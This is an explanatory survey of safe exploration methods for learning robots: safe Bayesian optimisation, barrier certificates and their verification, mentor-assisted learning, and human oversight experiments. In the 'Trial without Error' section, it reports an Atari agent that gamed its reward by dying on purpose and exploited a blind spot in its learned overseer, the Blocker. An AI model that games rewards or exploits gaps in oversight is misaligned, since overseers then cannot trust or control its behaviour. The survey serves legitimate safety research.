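Engineers can prepare a policy for such differences by varying the simulated conditions. If half of the braking robot's training runs are on wet floors, it will probably learn to start braking at more than 1.2 m. But in a simulation that matches the real warehouse, the floor is wet in only 1 run out of 10,000, so a robot that crashes on every wet floor would still meet a limit of 0.001 collisions per run.

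## Safe exploration and learned safety certificates in robotics

A robot that starts by braking 1.5 m from an obstacle could learn to brake later without colliding if each safe run provided evidence of which slightly later settings are also safe. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes this kind of inference. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator. SafeOpt treats the AI and its surroundings as one black box that turns a setting into a score, so it needs no model of either, but it requires knowledge of how smoothly the score changes.

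Other methods train a neural network to act as a barrier function, often together with the controller. Both approaches aim for a stronger guarantee than a limit on average safety violations. SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, no trial will be unsafe, and a valid barrier function rules out unsafe states altogether.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

Engineers give SafeOpt a score f(x) that it can measure for any setting x, a threshold h, and at least one setting they know to be safe. A setting is unsafe if its score is below h. For the braking robot, x could be the distance at which it starts to brake, f(x) could be the gap left once it has stopped, and h could be zero.

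After each trial, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This statistical model gives every setting a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the settings already tried and grows further away. A function called the kernel determines how quickly it grows. SafeOpt then computes a lower confidence bound

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

where the scaling factor β controls how cautious the bound is. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

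ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the score. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, SafeOpt next tries the one with the most uncertain score.

Suppose the floor is always dry. Braking 1 cm later leaves a gap 1 cm smaller, so L is 1. Suppose also that the model estimates a gap of 0.8 m at the 1.5 m setting, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. With β = 2, the lower bound on the gap is 0.7 m, so the robot may try any setting down to 0.8 m. With β = 10, the lower bound is 0.3 m, so the robot may go no lower than 1.2 m.

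The safety proof requires the true score to stay within βσ(x) of the estimate at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that achieves this:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here R limits the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of settings tried so far. An engineer can compute all of these terms except ‖f‖, which measures the complexity of the unknown function f. It is the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

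### A number that engineers cannot look up

One popular kernel has the shape of a smooth bump. If f is a sum of such bumps with heights αᵢ and centres xᵢ, then

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is the kernel. A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of about 1.4. But the norm also depends on how the function's shape compares with the kernel's. A bump of height 1 that is only 75% as wide as the kernel has a norm of 1.26. At 71% of the width the norm is about 2.4, and at 70% it is infinite, although the last two curves look almost the same.

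Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt is safe in practice while it depends on such a limit. A very high guess doesn't solve the problem, because it widens the confidence bounds until the algorithm finds no new setting safe enough to try, and engineers can't tell how high the guess would have to be.

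### What happened when programmers guessed

Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced the proven β with a guess, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The second term in the formula is never negative, so the proven β is at least as large as the norm. Fiedler and colleagues tested the guess on artificial functions with a norm of 10, for which β = 2 is less than a fifth of the proven value.

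They first checked the confidence bounds alone. For each of 100 random functions they generated 10,000 data sets, and with β = 2 the bounds failed to contain the function for 27% of the data sets on average. They then ran SafeOpt itself, which broke the safety limit in about 4% of runs on average and in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function.

The table gives the results for all 100 functions. The last column shows how far the algorithm got from the safety threshold towards the best possible score.

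| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed as 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

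The proven bound kept SafeOpt safe, but nearly a third of the runs never got started even with the correct norm, which helps to explain why programmers avoid the bound. Guessing a low norm lets the algorithm explore and usually does no harm. With a guess of 2.5, the average share of unsafe runs was below the theoretical limit of 1%. But an engineer tunes one particular robot, whose score may resemble the worst function rather than the average one.

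A wrong kernel can lead to unsafe runs even when the norm is correct. When Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel four times too wide, unsafe runs reappeared. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also cites violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings. According to the paper, guessed values often invalidate the guarantees but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

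Newer methods still make this assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the norm as known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption about the robot's dynamics instead of a score. Engineers can start from a simulator, so that the norm has to cover the difference between the simulator and the real robot, but they still need a trustworthy limit on that difference.

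### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

To avoid the norm, Fiedler and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It adds a setting x′ to the safe set if a measured score y at some setting x satisfies

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

where E is a limit on the measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can't fall by more than L|x − x′| between x and x′. This guarantee holds always, not just with high probability. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a poor choice of β can now only slow the learning down.

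LoSBO's perfect safety record in the table follows from the theorem, because L was valid in the experiment. Fiedler and colleagues set L by measuring the slope of each function on a fine grid, including the function's unsafe parts, and adding 10%. Nobody can do this with a real robot, because the trials needed to estimate L must themselves be safe. Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and either would be a partial world model.

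Some systems have no useful Lipschitz constant. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that multiplies its error by a fixed number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. If the score is the final error, any valid Lipschitz constant must be above 100 million, so LoSBO could hardly move from its starting point.

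The error limit E is just as important. Suppose the braking robot's floor may be wet, and f(x) is the gap that would remain on a wet floor. A dry run overstates this gap by 0.5 m. If E is 0.5 m and a dry run at the 1.5 m setting leaves a gap of 0.8 m, LoSBO accepts settings down to 1.2 m, which is the true limit on a wet floor. An engineer who considers only sensor errors might set E to 2 cm. LoSBO would then accept settings down to 0.72 m, at which the robot would crash on a wet floor.

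### Estimating the norm from data

Another repair keeps SafeOpt's confidence bounds but estimates the real function's norm during the trials. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate random functions that fit the measurements so far and whose norms they can calculate. They assume that the average of these norms is at least as large as the real function's norm.

The 2025 version replaces this with the assumption that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption lets the algorithm rank the norms, much as conformal prediction ranks errors. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions and uses a norm near the top of the ranking as its limit, ignoring at most about the highest 8%. A neural network may raise the limit, but the proof doesn't depend on the network.

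Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it was too low for two of them, well within the 10% their settings allow. But they built the test functions from random bumps too, so the test provides little evidence about whether a real robot's score behaves like a random function. They acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that the real function comes from, and that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function.

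The guarantee is also modest. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that all trials will be safe with probability at least 89.1% (0.9 × 0.99). Stricter settings would raise the estimated norm and make the robot explore more slowly.

In simulated tasks that included landing a spacecraft, the algorithm improved the controllers without a violation. SafeOpt repeatedly crashed the lander when given too low a norm, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when given a high one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) is a more recent attempt to estimate the norm from samples.

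### Accepting some unsafe trials

Online conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee in exchange for making no assumptions about the safety function. It adjusts its error limits after every trial, widening them when they prove too narrow. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use it to keep the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen rate α. If the safety measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ and requires a limit on how often large measurement errors occur.

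With α = 5%, a series of 100 trials may include five unsafe ones. This can be acceptable when an unsafe trial means that a small robot falls over and someone can pick it up, but not when a failure would be catastrophic.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also tolerates violations up to a given rate, and returns to an established policy when a new choice looks too risky. In its experiments, violations stayed below that rate. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a barrier function that permits violations up to a set probability, even after training. During training, violations occurred when the algorithm could not find an action that satisfied its constraints.

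### From scores to certificates

SafeOpt evaluates a whole run by its score, whereas a certificate covers each state the robot passes through. A Lyapunov function, which is related to the barrier function but predates it, is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step from every state where its value is at most c, then a system that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually reaches the target. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl behaves this way, with its energy as the Lyapunov function.

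*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines a Lyapunov function with a Gaussian process that learns the robot's dynamics. The method checks that the function's value decreases at each state on a grid, even under the worst prediction within the confidence bounds, and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. The robot gathers data only inside the region that passes this check, and the region grows as the predictions improve. In simulation, the controller learned to balance a pendulum better without letting it fall.

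The method starts from a rough physical model and a controller that is safe near the target. It also needs Lipschitz constants, reliable confidence bounds and a suitable Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that learning safely in this way is impossible without further assumptions, because a tiny change to the controller of a discontinuous system can completely change the system's behaviour.

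### Training a neural barrier function

Engineers can rarely write down a barrier function for a complicated robot, so many researchers train a neural network B to be one. In a common version, B has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every dangerous state.
- Wherever B is zero or positive, it changes at a rate of at least −cB, for some positive constant c.

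The last condition lets B fall while it is large but stops it from falling once it reaches zero. Training turns each condition into a penalty, which is zero for any sample that meets the condition. If B is 0.03 in a sampled dangerous state, for example, the penalty is 0.03. Training adjusts B and the controller together to reduce the average penalty.

Adjusting the controller requires knowing how a different action would have changed the next state. This can be calculated from equations of motion, but a record of a black-box system contains only what happened. *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022) therefore fits a rough model of the dynamics to recorded data. It calculates the penalty for violations from the real next state and uses the rough model only to determine the direction in which to change the controller. An error in the model can misdirect the training, but violations in the data are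 still penalized. Using the model for both purposes made the controller less safe.

### What "nearly 100%" safety measured

Qin and colleagues tested SABLAS in two simulations. In one, a drone flew through a city among 1,024 other drones, and in the other, a ship crossed a valley among 32 other ships. SABLAS achieved nearly 100% safety with about a tenth of the data that CPO and two Lagrangian methods used. Vehicles controlled by those three methods tended to brake near other vehicles and often failed to reach their goals in time, while those controlled by SABLAS usually reached theirs. SABLAS was trained only among stationary vehicles but also did well among moving ones.

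The safety figure is not the share of runs without a collision. It compares the time spent in danger with that of a controller that ignores safety:

relative safety = (a₁ − a₂)/(1 − a₂)

where a₁ is the fraction of time that the new controller spends out of danger and a₂ is the same fraction for the careless one. Suppose the careless controller is in danger 10% of the time. If the new controller has one collision lasting a second in every run of 1,000 seconds, then a₁ is 0.999 and relative safety is 99%, although every run includes a collision. The results also come from only 50 random runs per method, too few to say much about rare failures.

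Qin and colleagues write that the barrier function holds on the black-box system if training converges, but acknowledge that its conditions may fail between the samples. They trained on about a million samples, which, if spread evenly over the drone's eight state variables, would give fewer than six values per variable. The network also takes the states of the eight nearest vehicles as inputs, so the real coverage is much thinner. One uncovered state on the border of the safe region can be enough for the drone to leave it.

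Statistical theory can limit how often the conditions fail, but Qin and colleagues point out that no such limit is known under distribution shift.

### What formal checkers found

A formal checker looks for violations in all states, not only sampled ones. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact checker for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of artificial neuron. Such a network divides the states into regions and is linear within each. Only the regions on the border of the safe set matter, because a system has to cross that border to leave the set. The checker finds one border region, moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found them all, and tests whether the system's motion ever points outwards. It also checks that the starting states lie inside the border and the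 dangerous ones outside.

Ren and colleagues examined 24 candidate certificates for four systems and refuted seven.

| System | State variables | Certificates checked | Refuted | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 13 minutes |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 hours |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6.3 hours |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8.6 hours |

Seven of the 24 certificates were refuted, which shows that a trained certificate can be wrong even for a system with only two state variables. The researchers chose the systems and the networks, so this is not a failure rate for learned certificates in general. Larger networks did not prevent errors, since most of the refuted certificates were among the largest of their kind. An earlier checker could confirm only five of the 24 and gave no answer or ran out of memory on the rest, so a user could not have told a false certificate from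 one that was merely hard to check.

The main obstacle is computation time, since the check that took 8.6 hours was for a network with just 24 hidden neurons. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that uses bounds instead of exact calculations. It divides the states into small regions, computes simple upper and lower bounds on the network and the dynamics in each, and splits any region where the bounds are too loose to decide. The method certified all six test networks, including one with 512 hidden neurons in under two and a half minutes. The established solver dReal ran out of time on that network and one other. On a smaller network, dReal took over ten minutes and the new method took less than two seconds.

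The number of state variables and the shape of the function still affect the running time. The method took 36 minutes on another of the six networks, which had only 128 hidden neurons, because it had to examine three million regions.

Both checkers require information about how the system moves. Ren and colleagues use the system's equations, while Vertovec and colleagues need either the equations or guaranteed bounds on them, which a Lipschitz constant can provide. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods for learning barrier functions and controllers together still assume full knowledge of the system.

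For a black-box robot, engineers could check the certificate against a fitted model like the one in SABLAS, but the proof would cover the robot only if they also had a limit on the model's error in every state. Qin and colleagues report an average error, below 20% of the typical rate of change, which does not provide that limit.

### The evidence from real robots

Fiedler, Tokmak and their colleagues counted violations on artificial functions or in simulators, and SABLAS has been tested only in simulation. Qin and colleagues warn that real sensors could make SABLAS harder to train, because it estimates how fast B changes from two readings taken a moment apart. If the readings are 0.01 s apart and each value of B may be off by 5 mm, the estimated rate may be off by 1 m/s. The braking robot's barrier function falls at this rate when the robot starts braking on a wet floor, so noise could hide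 the violation or make a safe stop look like a violation. Qin and colleagues suggest filtering the readings, and add that moderate noise can make the trained controller more robust.

Tokmak and colleagues tested their algorithm on hardware. It tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, and it clearly improved the controller in 30 trials without a violation. The trials were not independent, since the algorithm chose each setting based on earlier results, but even 30 independent trials without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% per trial. The experiment also began with a setting the researchers knew was safe, and a pendulum that falls over can be restarted.

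## What cannot be learned safely without prior knowledge

Safe exploration always starts from something engineers already know, such as the initial safe setting that SafeOpt needs or the rough robot model that Cheng and colleagues recommend. Even a cleverer algorithm would need such knowledge, as an argument about two possible worlds shows.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the braking robot has driven only on bare concrete. A shortcut crosses a newly painted floor that ends at the edge of a loading dock. If the paint grips as well as concrete, the shortcut saves time on every later run. If the paint is slick, the robot slides off the dock and breaks. Everything the robot has recorded so far is equally likely in both cases.

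Suppose a robot could take a shortcut that is safe in one world but slippery in another, where taking it would break the robot. The robot's data are the same in both worlds until it takes the shortcut, so the probability p that it ever does so is also the same. It breaks with probability p in the slippery world and misses the shortcut's benefit with probability 1 − p in the safe one. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. Guaranteeing safety in both worlds requires p to be zero, so the robot never learns whether the shortcut was safe.

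*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Theorists can avoid it by assuming that the system can recover from every mistake, has enough prior knowledge, or can ask for help. Most make the first assumption, for example by supposing that someone resets the system after each episode. Others judge a system only by how well it acts from its current state. By that standard, a robot lying broken below the dock counts as acting optimally, because no action available to it would be better.

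The robot could solve the problem without full equations of motion, using a measurement of the paint's grip or a report from a colleague who has walked on it. The argument shows only that a system can't learn safely when its sole source of information is the consequences of its own actions. This holds however well people understand the AI, because the missing knowledge is about the world.

### Asking a mentor

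Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much a mentor can help an agent avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who chooses the action. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happens, not how likely it was.

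This objective is stricter than the usual one in online learning, where researchers add up payoffs and count an algorithm as successful if its average shortfall per round tends to zero. Suppose an agent takes an extra risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. Its average extra risk tends to zero as T grows, but for 10,000 rounds the extra risk is 1% each time, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds minus the agent's, and require this difference to tend to zero. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also tend to zero, since otherwise it could ask every time.

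To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

L works like a Lipschitz constant, limiting how much the risk can change when the agent reuses the mentor's action from a similar situation. If the mentor starts braking at 1.3 m on one floor, 1.3 m should be almost as safe on a floor with almost the same grip. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from those it has asked the mentor about.

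Local generalisation needs a measure of distance that reflects danger. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a suitable measure must treat the two as very different. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor follows a simple policy.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

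Local generalisation is still too weak by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1. In this worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never does.

The proof constructs a world with many small, unrelated problems. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is split into f equal sections, and in each section either action may be the perfectly safe one. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because the risk changes gradually, local generalisation holds, but the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn which action is safe in another.

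Suppose the agent faces a million rounds, L is 1, and it asks 1,000 times. With 10,000 sections, it never asks in at least 9,000 of them and has to guess there. If the safe actions follow no pattern, it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and never exceeds 1 in 20,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

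The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each risk would be so small that even an agent that always guessed wrong would have at least about a 61% chance of surviving.

### When the agent can stop asking

In that world, the mentor's behaviour follows no simple pattern. The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class of rules of the form "brake when the obstacle is closer than some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1.

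A finite VC dimension is enough for the proof if no small group of inputs is too probable. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a good learner. Threshold rules don't meet this condition, because the adversary can keep choosing inputs in the range where the threshold could still lie.

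The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and usually follows one drawn at random according to the weights. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not chosen for a sufficiently similar input.

The random questions limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The familiarity check limits the harm each time, because the agent only reuses an answer for inputs close to the one it asked about. The number of mistakes multiplied by the harm from each tends to zero. The number of questions stays manageable because a bounded region can contain only a limited number of inputs that are far apart, although the full proof counts them separately for each action.

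The risk depends on the planned length of the run and doesn't shrink as the run goes on. For a longer planned run, the agent uses a stricter standard of familiarity from the start, so it asks the mentor more questions in total but a smaller share of the time. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless driver may be just as reckless.

### Mistakes that change the future

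The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, but a robot that slides off a dock never sees the inputs a careful driver would have seen. The 2025 paper therefore compares the reward the mentor would collect on its own path with the reward the agent collects on its own. If the mentor chooses Heaven and the agent chooses Hell in the first of T rounds, the regret is T − 1. The agent gets no resets, and there may be infinitely many states.

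Plaut and colleagues build the algorithm from a standard learner that sees the right answer after every round. They first change the learner so that it asks for the answer only at random. Adding the familiarity check then gives a guarantee against catastrophe similar to the earlier one. They also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The agent can do worse than the mentor either by choosing worse actions in the same state or by reaching worse states. Local generalisation now applies to the next state as well, so an action copied from a similar situation has nearly the same consequences, and the agent's path separates slowly from the mentor's. The average regret per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both tend to zero.

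A small average regret also limits the chance of an early catastrophe. Suppose the mentor earns the maximum of 1 unit in each of T rounds, and a catastrophe permanently reduces the agent's reward to zero. A catastrophe in the first half of the run then reduces the agent's total reward by at least T/2 units. If the average regret is 0.5% of the maximum reward, the probability of such a catastrophe is at most 1%.

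The agent may take a very long time to become self-sufficient. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T rounds, where n is the number of dimensions in a state. The bound falls to 1% after 10⁸ rounds if n is 1, 10¹⁶ rounds if n is 3, and 10⁴⁴ rounds if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could reduce these numbers significantly.

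According to the paper, the algorithm also isn't ready for practical use. It has to observe its state completely and know which class the mentor's policy belongs to. It must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. If the robot's camera can't distinguish slick paint from concrete, the robot will treat the shortcut as familiar and drive onto it without asking the mentor.

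### Keeping the worse world in mind

Cohen and Hutter use a pair of indistinguishable worlds to keep an agent safe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their Bayesian agent weighs a large collection of world models, as Bengio's proposed guardrail would. It takes the most probable models that together cover a fraction β of its belief, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. It is likely to defer to a mentor if the mentor seems able to earn much more, and always defers if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

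For any event that has not happened yet, such as driving off the dock, we can construct a copy of the true world model in which the reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then, both models predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay the same. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps considering the copy. The worst-case value of any action that causes the event is then zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

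Designers don't have to define the event or even think of it, as long as models in the collection can recognise it. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the copy's weight relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is 1%, keeping the risk below 1% requires the agent to consider all but one ten-billionth of its belief. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w and make this less extreme.

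Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero, but Cohen and Hutter can't say how soon this happens. As in Bengio's proposal, the true world must be in the collection, and exact calculations are feasible only for very simple collections. Plaut and colleagues chose local generalisation partly to avoid this problem, but the Bayesian agent needs no measure of similarity between situations.

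### Labels instead of accidents

An expert can identify an unsafe action without anyone having to try it. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that asks an expert between episodes to label actions as safe or unsafe. SABRE starts with a class of possible safety rules and a policy that engineers know to be safe. The agent may follow another policy only if it is safe under every rule that fits the labels so far. If the true rule is in the class and the labels are correct, the agent is guaranteed with certainty, rather than just high probability, never to take an unsafe action, even during training.

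Yes-or-no labels provide less information than measurements. If an expert labels braking at 1.5 m safe and braking at 0.9 m unsafe, the labels don't show which distances in between are safe. But asking about the midpoint each time narrows this 60 cm gap to less than 1 cm in six answers. SABRE similarly looks for states that the remaining candidate rules classify differently, so the number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

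In a small simulated task with 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions in any of five repetitions and earned nearly the best possible reward. It asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learner earned a similar reward but took many unsafe actions while learning. The task was built to satisfy SABRE's assumptions, so the result doesn't show how often real experts mislabel an action. For example, an expert who didn't know about wet floors might label braking at 0.8 m as safe.

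### A person who watches every move

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human oversight in three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over. They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games.

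The agent was not allowed to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong or to shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders. With oversight, it caused no catastrophes in either game, compared with more than 10,000 in each without oversight. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including an agent that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

In Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated the level. An early version of the Blocker failed to detect the danger in the top right corner of the screen, and after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait there for the Coyote. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but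 the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

Large penalties without blocking didn't eliminate catastrophes in any of the games. In Pong, a fully trained agent still tried to enter the forbidden area in about 1.2% of episodes, because it kept forgetting what it had learned. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choices.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents take much longer to reach every danger,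 the estimate was at least a year.

Human oversight thus takes more work as failures become rarer. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reduces this work by training a second agent to decide when to intervene in a real robot's actions, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person still standing by as a backup. Cohen and Hutter point out that even a tireless overseer may miss the start of a chain of events that leads to disaster, although the same person might never have started it if they had been the one acting.

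### Does a competent controller contain a model?

Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If they were right, a successful black-box controller would have a world model hidden inside it, however it learned.

The good regulator theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. That response can be the same in every state. For example, a robot that brakes 1.5 m before every obstacle avoids collisions on both dry and wet floors, but its behaviour contains no information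 about floors. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different version that covers every good regulator. Suppose the agent and its environment start in a set of acceptable joint states and never leave it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with that internal state. Because the system never leaves the set, these beliefs change consistently as new observations arrive.

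The model that an observer attributes to a system may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its supposed belief about the door never changes. The observer also has to supply the environment's dynamics and the set of acceptable states. A barrier function describes a set that the system never leaves, so an engineer who can identify such a set already has a safety proof. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

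Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by considering agents that can pursue many goals. They prove that if an agent is good enough at long sequences of subgoals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. To recover this model, they give the agent a choice between two goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose the robot can succeed either by skidding in at most k of its next n stops or by skidding in more than k. A competent robot pursues the more likely option, so the value of k at which it switches reveals how often it skids.

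If an outcome has probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/[(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

where n is the number of subgoals in a sequence and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The table shows the bound for n = 101 and δ = 10%.

| True probability | Largest possible error | Error compared with the probability |
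|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 percentage points | 0.15 times |
| 1% | 1.5 percentage points | 1.5 times |
| 0.01% | 0.15 percentage points | 15 times |

A competent agent therefore has to know about common outcomes but not rare ones. It could treat a wet floor that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The agent would have to be competent at sequences of about 22,000 subgoals to reduce its largest possible error to that probability.

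Agents that optimise only for the next step need no model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that makes the best choice whatever the true probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their main result to agents that see only part of their environment, and assumes competence at a narrower range of goals.

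### A hidden model and one that a verifier can use

Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check safety. This would help most where an agent's model of its environment is better than any that people could write by hand. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities of moving between states with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

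A verifier needs a sound model, one that allows everything that can happen. A low average error isn't enough, because the recovered model may still omit the rare events that matter most, as the table shows. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Nothing in such a world is irreversible, so the theorem doesn't cover catastrophic failures.

People must also supply the list of states and describe goals using those states. If the list for the warehouse doesn't distinguish painted floors from concrete, the recovered model won't either. The method also relies on the agent choosing competently between the goals it is given, and people would have to establish that competence another way.

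Extraction can't supply knowledge the agent never had, either. If the robot has driven only on concrete, and neither its designers nor a mentor has told it about paint, its hidden model contains only a guess about whether the shortcut is safe.

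## Limiting the outputs of an AI system that nobody has modelled

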